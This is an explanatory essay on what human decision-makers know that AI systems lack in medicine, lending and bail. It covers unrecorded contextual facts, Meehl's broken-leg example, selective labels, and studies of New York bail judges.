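# Information that people have and AI systems lack in high-stakes decisions

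## What people may know that an AI system does not

AI systems that help hospitals, banks and courts make decisions about individual people work from recorded data. The doctor or loan officer who shares the decision may also know things that nobody wrote down. For example, a radiologist reading a chest X-ray may have heard from the patient about a fall from a ladder last week, while an AI system reading the same X-ray receives only the image. If the image shows a faint line across one rib, the fall gives the radiologist an additional reason to suspect a fracture.

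Image reading is the most common use of medical AI. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, published in November 2026, counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list. Of these, 780 interpret images or signals, and 709 of those are radiology devices.

Describing the radiologist's advantage exactly requires five terms. A *model* is a system that has learned from past data to turn facts about a case into a prediction or recommendation. *Features* are the recorded facts about a case that the model receives, such as blood pressure, income or the brightness of each pixel in a scan. The *training data* are the past cases or texts from which the model learned, such as an archive of old X-rays with the diagnoses doctors gave at the time. The *decision-time input* is what the model receives about the present case at the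 time of the decision. *Contextual information* is what the human decision-maker knows about the case but the model does not receive, which here is the fall from the ladder.

Whether a fact counts as contextual depends on the model. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a planning system for emergency care that uses health data to predict what resources each patient's treatment will need. The staff know that a patient who does not speak the language will need more resources. The system cannot easily assess language ability, but a nurse could quickly enter it on a form, and the model could then use it like any other feature.

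Researchers often use symbols to represent the difference between what people and AI systems know. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) represents all the information about patient *i* as a pair, *Z* = (*X*, *D*), where *X* is the features available to both the human and the algorithm, and *D* is the contextual information available only to the human. The paper uses this scheme to generate artificial patients for an experiment in which people assign 20 patients to 10 appointment slots with two places each. By construction, *D* makes the human's estimates more accurate. This is a reasonable design for studying teamwork, but it assumes the human advantage and so is not evidence for it. In a real clinic, *D* might be irrelevant to the outcome, or the doctor might misread it.

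### Missing knowledge and missing facts

When an AI system makes a mistake that a person would have avoided, people tend to say it "didn't know". This can mean that the system lacked either general knowledge or a fact about the case, and the two problems need different remedies.

A model trained only on X-rays of adults will probably misread some children's growth plates. These bands of cartilage near the ends of children's bones can look like fractures to an untrained eye. A hospital can close this gap in the training data by collecting X-rays of children and retraining the model.

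If a patient fell from a ladder but the model's input at the time of the decision does not mention it, more training cannot supply that fact. With more past cases, the model could learn how many patients with similar images had fallen, but it still could not determine with certainty whether this patient had. Someone has to ask the patient and give the model the answer. That answer helps only if the model has learned how falls affect ribs.

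Large language models have greatly narrowed the gap in general knowledge between people and AI systems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from February 2026, reports that their scores on tests of medical knowledge are now high enough to pass the US medical licensing exam, but that excelling at such tasks on a computer does not translate into accurate performance in clinical settings. There are several possible reasons, including how doctors and patients use what the model tells them. Another possible reason is that whoever wrote the exam question has already found the relevant facts and put them on the page. In a consultation somebody has to discover those facts, and even a model with perfect medical knowledge would depend on that.

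### Information and capability

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) sort such differences into two kinds in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. They treat any decision-maker, human or machine, as something that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision. If a human and a model reach different decisions, then either they took in different information or they processed it differently. *Information asymmetry* is a difference in what the human and the model know about a case, as in the ladder example. *Capability asymmetry* is a difference in how well they use the same information. The growth plates are an example of this, because a children's radiologist would read the same image better than the model.

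Hemmer and colleagues point out that some information never reaches a model because, for technical or economic reasons, nobody has digitised it. They say people may have more information about context and rare events. Their example is also the radiologist, who can talk to the patient and consult the medical record while the model analyses pixels. The conversation may exist only in the radiologist's memory, but the medical record may well be on a computer already, in which case the model lacks it only because nobody has connected the two.

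AI systems can also have information that people lack. A driving assistance system may act on readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, which the driver cannot access while driving. In emergency care, the staff who know that a patient needs an interpreter cannot keep track of which resources are free at any given moment, but a computer can. Because a person and an AI system may each have information the other lacks in the same decision, it makes little sense to ask which is better informed in general.

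Capability asymmetry also favors people in some ways and models in others. Hemmer and colleagues write that people can take on a new decision task after a few trials, and that they bring to it a lifetime of experience and beliefs about the physical and social world. Models need vast amounts of training data, and their experience is limited to the cases they were given until somebody updates them. But they process far more material, far faster, and detect smaller variations in it. Most of the research behind this comparison dates from before 2025, and part of it is out of date, because language models can now often learn a task from a few examples in their instructions. Improving models doesn't reduce information asymmetry in the same way, because a more capable model uses its input better but doesn't receive more of it.

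When people outperform a model, it can be hard to tell whether the difference comes from information or capability. Doctors may have seen something the model did not receive, or they may simply read the scan better. One way to find out is to give both exactly the same input, so that any remaining difference comes from capability. To isolate the effect of information, researchers can instead give people something the model lacks. Hemmer and colleagues did this by giving people, but not their price model, a photograph of a house.

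### The broken leg

The idea that a person may know the one fact that matters is much older than modern AI. Its best-known version comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl asked whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after parole or whether an applicant will do well at law school.

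*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the earliest study that Meehl found, from 1928, in which a simple formula was at least as accurate as two prison psychiatrists. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job, giving each factor a 0 or a 1 and adding up the result. He then compared these scores with the psychiatrists' opinions on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time for the score and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would violate it were right 51% of the time for the score and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

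Later reviews had similar results. William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons in 2000. Formulas did clearly better in 46% of them, experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in 48%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured experts. These results are decades old and concern simple formulas, and today's models are far stronger.

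Meehl assumed, however, that the expert and the formula have the same data. Recht shows that the formula then wins almost by definition. For example, if 30% of the prisoners who look identical on paper go on to reoffend, nothing in the data separates them, so they must all get the same prediction. The prediction that scores best on average under the usual scoring rules is 30%, and counting past cases gives that number if the future resembles the past. An expert who sees only the same data can at best match the count.

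A person may know something about a particular case that a formula does not take into account. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will correctly put the chance near zero. The formula will still give 90% because its features do not include whether the professor has a broken leg, although it may be perfectly accurate about Fridays in general.

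Meehl did not conclude that experts should overrule a formula whenever they feel that a case is special. In later work with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he developed the worry that people see broken legs too often. In an invented example, the professor goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays and stays at home on the other 10, 4 of them for a reason as decisive as a broken leg. A formula that always predicts the cinema is right 90 times. An observer spots all 4 decisive reasons, but also predicts a night at home on 10 other Fridays because the professor has a cough or seems tired, and on 9 of these the professor goes anyway. The observer is right 86 times, fewer than the formula, because the 9 false exceptions outnumber the 5 nights at home that the observer predicted correctly.

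Meehl wanted a record of how accurate experts' predictions are in the cases they call exceptions to the formula. If their predictions in those cases are still less accurate than the formula's, they would do better not to override it. This standard is demanding but fair, because an expert who can really recognise exceptions will meet it.

In *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, Yaniv and Hogarth (1993) proposed that the relative accuracy of people and statistical models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. This makes Meehl's result compatible with the broken leg example. When both have the same data, the formula has the advantage. When the person knows an extra fact, the outcome depends on how much that fact matters and how well the person uses it. Yaniv and Hogarth also argued that combining the two predictions can help, since their strengths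 differ. Research on business forecasting supports this. Hemmer and colleagues report that Sanders and Ritzman found in 1995 that forecasts could improve when a statistical prediction was combined with that of a person who knew the context.

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), a more recent theoretical paper, takes the opposite side. A model uses one fixed list of inputs for everyone, while a human evaluator can ask each person about whatever is unusual in their case. A doctor may learn in conversation that a patient is fasting, which changes what dizziness means, but the patient cannot tell a model this if fasting is not on its list. The paper compares a human who gets a few facts chosen to suit the individual with a model that gets many facts chosen in advance. Even if the human gets the most favourable selection possible, the average benefit of tailoring shrinks towards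 zero, under the paper's assumptions, as the number of potentially relevant facts grows. This is because the outcome depends on so many facts, in such complicated combinations, that a few of them are unlikely to change the assessment much. People who want an accurate assessment should then prefer the model. This can hold with as few as 14 facts if the human gets 10% of them and the model gets 90%.

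The main version of the argument assumes that patients cannot tell which of the less usual facts about themselves matter for the assessment. Iakovlev and Liang show that the result can fail if patients do know this, or if only a few facts matter and the patient can mention them all. Someone with a broken leg is in that position. The comparison also leaves out cases in which the human has information that the model cannot get, for example because of privacy rules. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect much from conversation in general, but it is much weaker when applied to the radiologist who has heard about the ladder.

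## Why some information is never recorded

Before a model can use a fact about a patient or a borrower, a person or an instrument has to notice it, somebody has to write it down, the record has to be digital, and the model has to have access to it. The radiologist knew about the fall from the ladder, but the information went no further. Other facts are lost at earlier or later steps, and where a fact is lost affects whether people know more than the model and what it would take to close the gap.

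### Four places where facts get lost

Some facts are never recorded because no person or instrument detects them. A patient's heart may beat irregularly for ten minutes during the night and be back to normal by the morning examination. If the patient slept through it and wore no monitor, nobody knows that it happened. The model's prediction may be less accurate as a result, but the doctor has no advantage, because the doctor doesn't know about the episode either.

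People notice other facts but don't write them down. A patient tells the nurse that nothing hurts, then winces while getting out of bed. The nurse mentions this to the doctor, and neither adds it to the notes. They then know something the model doesn't, for as long as they remember it. Much of what loan officers learn by meeting borrowers also goes unrecorded.

A fact may also be recorded only on paper. Suppose a patient brings a handwritten letter from a doctor abroad that mentions an allergy, and the clinic puts it in a paper folder. Anyone who opens the folder can read about the allergy, but the model cannot. This kind of gap is often the easiest to fix, since somebody can scan the letter.

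Finally, a fact may be stored digitally where the model cannot access it. In the United States this happens with "buy now, pay later" loans, which typically let a shopper pay for a purchase in four equal parts over six weeks. According to a Federal Reserve analysis described in *Could You Have More Debt Than Your Credit Report Shows?* (Blankenship, 2026), most of these lenders do not report the loans to credit bureaus, which compile people's borrowing histories. One reason is that the loans do not fit the bureaus' existing systems. In 2025, 16% of US adults used such loans, up from 10% in 2021.

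A credit card company that relies on credit bureaus cannot see this debt when it assesses an applicant, but the lender that made the loan can. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2026) notes that these lenders commonly use a borrower's own repayment data when deciding on further loans. The same fact can therefore be a feature of one company's model and a hidden variable for another's, affecting the outcome without being among the model's features.

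Buy now, pay later loans are usually small, averaging $142 in 2022 according to Michigan Public (2025), but they can add up. FICO's *Modernizing Credit Scoring for the BNPL Era* cites an analysis by the US consumer finance regulator in which about 63% of borrowers had several of these loans at once, and roughly a third borrowed from more than one provider. FICO has an interest in the problem because it sells credit scores, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had developed a new one that takes these loans into account. However, a score can only count loans that lenders report. A loan officer can't see unreported loans either, but can ask the applicant about them.

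### Facts that are hard to capture

The simplest technical obstacle is the lack of a suitable sensor. A doctor may notice a fruity smell on the breath of a patient with diabetes, which can signal a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Few clinics have an instrument that records smells, so an AI system receives this clue only if the doctor types it in.

Some facts also change faster than people record them. If the number of free beds on a ward changes every 20 minutes and a nurse updates the list once an hour, the list will usually be wrong for at least 40 minutes of each hour. This can be worse than having no list, because a model given the old number may treat it as current.

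Some knowledge also goes unrecorded because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from skills such as cycling. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. They attend to the ride as a whole while relying on many small movements, and they ride worse if they concentrate on the movements themselves.

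Polanyi argued that recognition works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to recognise it in patients only by practising at the bedside.

People can make some of this knowledge explicit. In experiments that Polanyi describes, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. Once somebody had identified the right syllables, anyone could observe them. Similarly, studies of skilled movement can identify some of the muscular acts involved. Polanyi thought such studies would always be incomplete, because a learner still has to discover how to combine those acts.

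Experts' inability to explain some of what they know was a serious obstacle for the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules that experts had to state. It is a much smaller obstacle for models that learn from examples. A radiologist may be unable to explain how a tumour looks different from a harmless shadow, but a model can learn the difference from thousands of labelled images because the images contain the clues.

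Tacit knowledge is still a barrier when no one records the clues behind a judgment. One of Polanyi's examples is percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and judges what lies beneath from the sound and the feel. If the doctor writes only "dull on the left side", a model receives the conclusion but cannot check it or learn the skill.

### When recording pays

Even a fact that is easy to capture costs something to record. A hospital that wants its model to use a new fact has to add a question to a form, connect the answers to the model and retrain it. Staff then have to ask the question and enter the answer for every patient. Recording pays only if

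*N* × *g* > *F* + *N* × *c*

where *N* is the number of decisions, *g* is the average gain per decision, *F* is the fixed cost and *c* is the cost per case. The gain is an average over all cases, including the many in which the answer changes nothing.

Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 emergency patients a year and considers adding two questions. One asks whether the patient takes blood thinners, which is common, and the other asks about recent contact with a particular industrial chemical, which is very rare. Each question costs $40,000 to set up and 50 cents per patient to ask. All numbers here are invented, and the comparison covers one year.

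| | Blood thinners | Rare chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the answer is yes | 5,000 | 10 |
| Gain for each of these patients | $40 | $2,000 |
| Total gain | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Fixed cost | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of asking all 50,000 patients | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Gain minus costs | $135,000 | −$45,000 |

The question about the chemical does 50 times more good for each patient it helps, but the hospital would lose money by asking it, no matter how many patients it asked. Asking costs 50 cents per patient, and the average gain is only 40 cents. If software cut the cost of asking to 10 cents, the question would pay for itself at about 133,000 patients, so three hospitals of this size could afford it together.

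An organisation that records only what is worth the effort will leave out rare facts first, because each one matters to very few people. But there are many rare facts. If 1,000 facts each apply to 1 patient in 5,000, independently of one another, about 18% of patients have at least one that applies to them.

A doctor can deal with rare facts more cheaply by asking about the chemical only when a patient has puzzling symptoms. Asking 100 times a year would cost $50 at the same price per question, and no form would need redesigning, but the doctor has to think of asking.

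Whether information is recorded also depends on who benefits. A "buy now, pay later" lender that reports its loans bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other lenders. A fact can therefore go unrecorded even when the total benefit of recording it would exceed the cost.

Recording information about a case can cost much more than typing it. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular recipient can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky, but so are ordinary facts if there are very many of them, if the recipient lacks the background to understand them, or if their owner charges for access. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study of 26 international technology projects, in which transferring know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of total project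 costs, and 19% on average.

von Hippel also argues that the incentive to make information easier to transfer grows with the number of times people will need it. The travel industry spent heavily on putting flight schedules and hotel reservations into shared databases because so many customers would use them. This is the same reasoning as in the recording rule.

Deciding what to record is harder when nobody knows which facts will matter. Von Hippel describes a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. To find the causes, engineers travelled back and forth between their laboratory and the factory. No single piece of information was very costly to send, but the engineers could not tell which pieces they needed until they had worked on the problem in the factory. To be safe, they would have had to transfer "effectively the entire use environment". Storing and sending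 data has become far cheaper since then, but that doesn't help a hospital decide which questions to put on its form.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may know that a vessel is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent may know of an opportunity that will be gone tomorrow. Hayek thought that such knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. He concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions that depend on it.

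This claim is too strong now that computers can store the free space on every ship separately instead of an average. Hayek's point about change holds up better. Local facts matter most just after something has changed, when records are most likely to be out of date. Hayek also thought that people on the spot need information about the wider economy, which in a market they get from prices.

### Law, secrecy and self-protection

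Privacy law deliberately keeps some facts from models. An organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs (data minimisation), so some facts are never recorded. It also generally may not use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for (purpose limitation), so other facts stay in a database that the model cannot use.

The World Economic Forum's *The data AI needs most is the data we protect most closely* describes how South Africa's largest grocery retailer and leading banks tested whether people's shopping could predict their creditworthiness. They used technology that lets organisations analyse data together without showing each other the underlying records. The article reports that the models scored 8 million people who had been invisible to lenders, that 3.2 million of them qualified for affordable credit they would otherwise have been refused, and that accuracy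 rose by 41%. The article promotes this technology, and it does not define accuracy or give repayment figures for the new borrowers. Still, the example shows that useful financial information can exist in digital form without being available to a bank's model or its loan officers.

Companies also keep data to themselves for commercial reasons. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a September 2025 essay by Trask and Strahm, explains that anyone who sells data sells a copy and loses control over it, so the buyer can use it for many purposes or compete with the seller by passing it on. Hospitals, banks and research institutions therefore often refuse to share data with AI companies. Von Hippel points out that companies can still share some information by signing confidentiality agreements or revealing only part of what they know.

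Individuals have reasons to withhold facts too. Hayek observed that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decision themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does. They may not want to cooperate if a record could be used against them. A patient may tell a doctor about heavy drinking but ask the doctor not to write it down in case an insurer sees it. A doctor may leave a suspicion out of the notes because the patient or a court could read it later. An employee may keep quiet about a useful trick if writing it down would make them easier to replace.

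Information that patients share only off the record is particularly hard to capture. A hospital could record every consultation, but patients who know about the recording may then withhold this information from the doctor, which would leave the doctor less informed without giving the model anything new.

### What language models have not read

Large language models learn mainly from text that people have published or put online. The largest training set that Trask and Strahm list, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, contains 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 180 terabytes. They compare such training sets with the estimated 180 zettabytes of data that the world has digitised, a billion times as much as Meta used. The comparison exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, because the larger figure includes data such as readings from industrial sensors. But it also includes health records,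 financial transactions and companies' unpublished research, most of which are private.

The stock of public text is much smaller. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there were around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and forecast that language models would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By this estimate, Meta's training set was a tenth as large as the stock. Training a model on all of this text would still leave out private records.

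The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants the US government to open more of its own data to AI developers, writes that many of the most valuable remaining datasets are proprietary, badly structured or otherwise hard to access. It adds that copyright lawsuits have made even openly available material riskier to use. AI companies pay people to write specialised material, but Trask and Strahm consider this expensive and limited in scale.

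Many old books and archives are missing simply because they have not been scanned or released. *Massively More Training Text* reports that Harvard University has made nearly a million copyright-free books available for training AI models. Google had already scanned these books for Google Books, so the release does not help with documents that exist only on paper.

Failures appear in public text less often than successes do. If ten laboratories try a treatment and only the two that see an improvement publish their results, a model that learns from the publications will overestimate how well the treatment works. The other eight laboratories saw no improvement, but their results may exist only in internal files or in the memories of the people who worked there.

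Some knowledge passes from person to person without anyone thinking it worth writing down. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying another group's gravitational wave detector. The way the original builder glued on certain parts might be critical, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighed them down with a copy of a physics journal. A language model trained on every paper about the detector would lack this detail, as would most physicists.

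For a decision about one person, gaps in the training text matter less than they may seem to, because a hospital can include the patient's private record in the model's input. The model can use the record without having seen it in training, but it still lacks whatever it could have learned by comparing millions of such records with the patients' outcomes.

### Emergency dispatch in Wales

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) shows how these losses combine in one workplace. It describes a control room in Wales that sends specialist teams, by helicopter or road, to give patients intensive care before they reach hospital. The ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the specialist teams go to about 15 of them. A critical care clinician and an experienced allocator, who helps coordinate the teams, choose these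 cases during 12-hour shifts.

A researcher spent over 50 hours in the control room and about as long in meetings and discussions with staff, then recorded the dispatchers' interactions during another 22 hours of observation. The dispatchers make up to three decisions about each call. They first read a single line of text and decide whether to open the call. If they open it, they read the call-taker's notes and decide whether to find out more, for example by listening to the call or contacting people at the scene. They then decide whether to send a team. They open over half of all calls but gather more information on fewer than 2%.

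The information they use is scattered.

| What the dispatchers use | Where it is | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Type of emergency, location and short description | The ambulance service's call list | Access to the list |
| The call-taker's notes and the caller's answers | The same system, a click or more away | Access to the notes |
| Descriptions from people at the scene, background sounds | Live phone and radio calls, sometimes video | Live audio and video feeds |
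| Wind, cloud and visibility | Several separate systems | A link to each system, and a way to select what matters for the route |
| Whether each team is free, and when it will be | The dispatchers' memory | A new system that somebody keeps up to date |
| Skills and equipment of ambulance crews near the scene | Official records that are often wrong, and people's memory | Corrected records |
| Hospital capacity and equipment problems today | Memory or paper | Repeated data entry throughout the shift |

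The status of the specialist teams is essential to the final decision, but it is "currently stored only in human memory". The dispatchers keep each other informed by talking. On average they exchanged an update about the overall situation every 4 minutes, more often than any other kind of message. During the busiest hour of one shift, 20 of the 24 messages about the overall situation were updates that nobody had asked for. In the emergency planning system mentioned earlier, by contrast, the computer kept track of free resources. Whether people or computers hold this information depends on what an organisation has chosen to put into its systems.

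Digital records also leave out some facts because call-takers follow a fixed set of questions for each type of emergency. If someone falls and a heavy object then lands on them, the call-taker may classify the case as a fall. The call-taker then asks about the height of the fall, and the record may omit the crushing, which is the more serious danger.

The service once let call-takers flag calls that might need a specialist team, to reduce the gap between call-takers and dispatchers. The call-takers found these cases hard to recognise. They flagged many that did not need a team and missed many that did, and the service eventually removed the function.

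To support the final decision, a model would need live data from all these sources, including some systems that do not yet exist. Wilson and colleagues expect this to be very expensive, though they give no figure. Software in a large ambulance service is closely interconnected, so a substantial change usually requires a full business case. The dispatchers would also have to enter every change in the teams' status, which would take attention away from patients. Under the recording rule, the burden per case is high because it includes the time of two very busy people.

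This evidence comes from one control room, and the study did not test a model. Some of the doubts about what an AI system could do come from the dispatchers, who did not believe, for example, that it could ask useful questions during a live call. They know the work best, but they may also prefer to keep the final decision for themselves. Software that listens to their conversations might capture some of the updates without typing, if it were reliable enough.

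Wilson and colleagues propose starting with the decision whether to open a call, by adding a simple score to the existing list. All the text dispatchers see at that point is already in one system. But the model would still lack information about how busy the dispatchers are, and they open more calls when things are quiet than when they are busy coordinating teams.

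## What missing information does to a prediction

A model can lack an important fact about some patients and still be right on average. Suppose 1,000 patients are about to have the same minor operation, and their records are identical in every feature the model uses. Fifty of them take a blood thinner that is missing from their records because they bought it abroad. Their risk of serious bleeding is 60%, while the other 950 have a risk of about 7.4%. The numbers in this example and its later versions are invented.

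Suppose 1,000 patients with otherwise identical records have an operation, and 50 of them take a blood thinner that the records omit. About 30 of those 50 will bleed, as will about 70 of the other 950, for a total of 100. A model trained on many earlier patients of this kind will therefore predict a 10% risk for all 1,000. The model is calibrated, because about 10% of the patients given that prediction do bleed. But the 50 patients on the blood thinner have a risk of about 60%, six times what the model predicts.

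Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use *U* for contextual information, which here is whether the patient takes the blood thinner. *X* again stands for the features, and *Y* is the outcome. Without *U*, the model can only estimate the average of the two risks, weighted by the size of each group:

P(*Y* given *X*) = 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 7.4% ≈ 10%

As with the fall from the ladder, more past cases do not help. The model's estimate of the average would typically be off by about 1 percentage point with 1,000 cases, and by about 0.03 percentage points with a million. More cases bring the estimate closer to 10%, the group's true average, but that figure is wrong for every patient in the group.

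A feature correlated with the hidden variable can partly make up for its absence. Many people take blood thinners because of an irregular heartbeat, so suppose the hospital adds this diagnosis to the model's features. Forty of the 50 patients on the drug have the diagnosis, as do 60 of the 950 who don't take it. If the irregular heartbeat itself has no effect on bleeding, the predictions change as follows.

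| Patients | Number | True risk | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner, irregular heartbeat | 40 | 60% | 10% | 28% |
| Blood thinner, regular heartbeat | 10 | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| No blood thinner, irregular heartbeat | 60 | 7.4% | 10% | 28% |
| No blood thinner, regular heartbeat | 890 | 7.4% | 10% | 8% |

The new model is still calibrated, and its predictions are better for most patients. But it now predicts nearly four times the true risk for 60 people, and its predictions for the 10 patients who take the drug and have a regular heartbeat are even lower than before.

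Some models also estimate how uncertain their predictions are, but they calculate this from the same features, so patients with identical features get identical estimates. A model might give a range of 7% to 60% for the risk, but it would give that range for all 1,000 patients. The outcomes don't reveal that a high-risk group exists either, since 1,000 patients with a risk of exactly 10% each would also have about 100 bleeds. Somebody has to ask the patients what they take, and how useful the answers are depends on what the surgeon would do differently because of them.

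Overall accuracy scores can also hide the problem. A common one is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for a bleed and 0 for none, so lower is better. The original model scores 0.090. A forecaster who knew who took the drug would score 0.077, only 15% lower. Suppose a doctor correctly gives the fifty patients who took the drug a 60% risk, but gives a random half of the others 0% and the rest 30%. The doctor would score 0.104, worse than the model, despite knowing the most important fact, which is who took the drug.

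The observer of Professor Glotz spotted every decisive reason to stay at home, but was likewise less accurate than the formula because the observer also saw false reasons. Alur and colleagues show mathematically that an algorithm can be much more accurate than an expert even when the expert's predictions contain information about *U* that no algorithm trained on *X* could provide. A model's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the expert knows nothing useful.

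### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far, the model has learned from patients who all had the operation. In a real hospital, the surgeons may ask patients about their medication and postpone the operation for those on a blood thinner. Suppose they catch 45 of the 50. Of the 955 patients they still operate on, about 73 bleed: 3 of the 5 on the drug and 70 of the 950 who aren't. The bleeding rate in the hospital's data is now 7.6%.

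A model trained on these data learns P(*Y* given *X* and operation), which is 7.6%. The risk for all patients with these features, P(*Y* given *X*), is 10%. The two probabilities differ because the surgeons chose patients using a hidden variable that affects bleeding. They would be equal if the surgeons had used only the features, or something irrelevant to bleeding.

Researchers call it the *selective labels* problem when outcomes are known only for the cases that earlier decision-makers chose. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* points out, decision-makers in both settings can see their mistakes only when they were lenient. Nobody finds out when a bank rejects someone who would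 have repaid.

Selective labels make a model hard to test as well as to train. If the hospital checks its model on the 955 patients who had the operation, the prediction of 7.6% will look perfect. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty of evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

### Judges and bail in New York

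The best-known attempt to get around this problem concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions in New York City with those of an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. The data contained no outcomes for the defendants the judges had jailed, and the judges might have learned things in the courtroom that nobody recorded.

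Some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to compare an algorithm with strict judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80 of 100 similar ones. Researchers can start with the 90 people the lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known, and have the algorithm remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if it were jailing them. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judges released. If fewer of them missed their court dates than in the strict judges' group, the algorithm was better at choosing whom else to jail, even though the strict judges could use what they saw in court.

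This comparison is fair to the strict judges, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would do alone. The lenient judges had already removed 10 people, perhaps using courtroom information, and this improved the algorithm's results. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. Estimating that requires an assumption about how those people would behave.

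In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here was measured mainly by failure to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

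However, these figures describe what would happen if the algorithm's choices took effect. Real judges can ignore an algorithm or change their behaviour because of it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it.

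Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, re-examined the New York decisions with weaker assumptions. A judge may disagree with an algorithm without predicting badly. The judge may know something about the defendant that the algorithm doesn't, or may think it worse to jail a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old with the same risk. Rambachan argues that because Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, their conclusions about judges' decisions depend on assuming that all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that their preferences do not depend on the defendant's characteristics. Rambachan instead examined each judge separately, without these assumptions.

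The method relies on the judge's decision threshold, the risk above which they would rather jail someone than release them. A judge who predicts accurately should release people below that threshold and jail people above it. Among defendants for whom a judge considers jail equally harmful, those released should therefore miss court less often than those jailed would have, whatever extra information the judge used.

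Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the lenient judges' cases narrow the range. Suppose a strict judge jails 30 of 100 defendants with short criminal records, and 10 of the 70 released miss court. Lenient judges jail only 4 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of the 96 released miss court. If everyone in such a group were released, between 18 and 22 would miss court, depending on the 4 who were jailed. Since only 10 of the people the strict judge released missed court, another 8 to 12 of the 30 in jail (27% to 40%) would have missed court if released.

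Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants with long records, and 45% of them miss court. The judge has released people who are riskier than those in jail. Private information cannot justify these releases, because a judge who used it well would have released only the safer defendants with long records.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used this method in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* to study the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. They found that at least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Those who did reacted too little to differences in the recorded facts, so they did not distinguish enough between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. The remaining judges may also make mistakes that the test cannot detect.

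The test requires an assumption about which characteristics affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several, such as race alone or race and age, and reached similar conclusions. But those conclusions could still be wrong if a judge's preferences depend on a characteristic that isn't recorded. For instance, if a judge is reluctant to jail married people, and married defendants are more likely to miss court, the judge will seem to predict badly when he is actually acting on a preference. The results may also be out of date, because New York substantially changed its bail rules in 2019.

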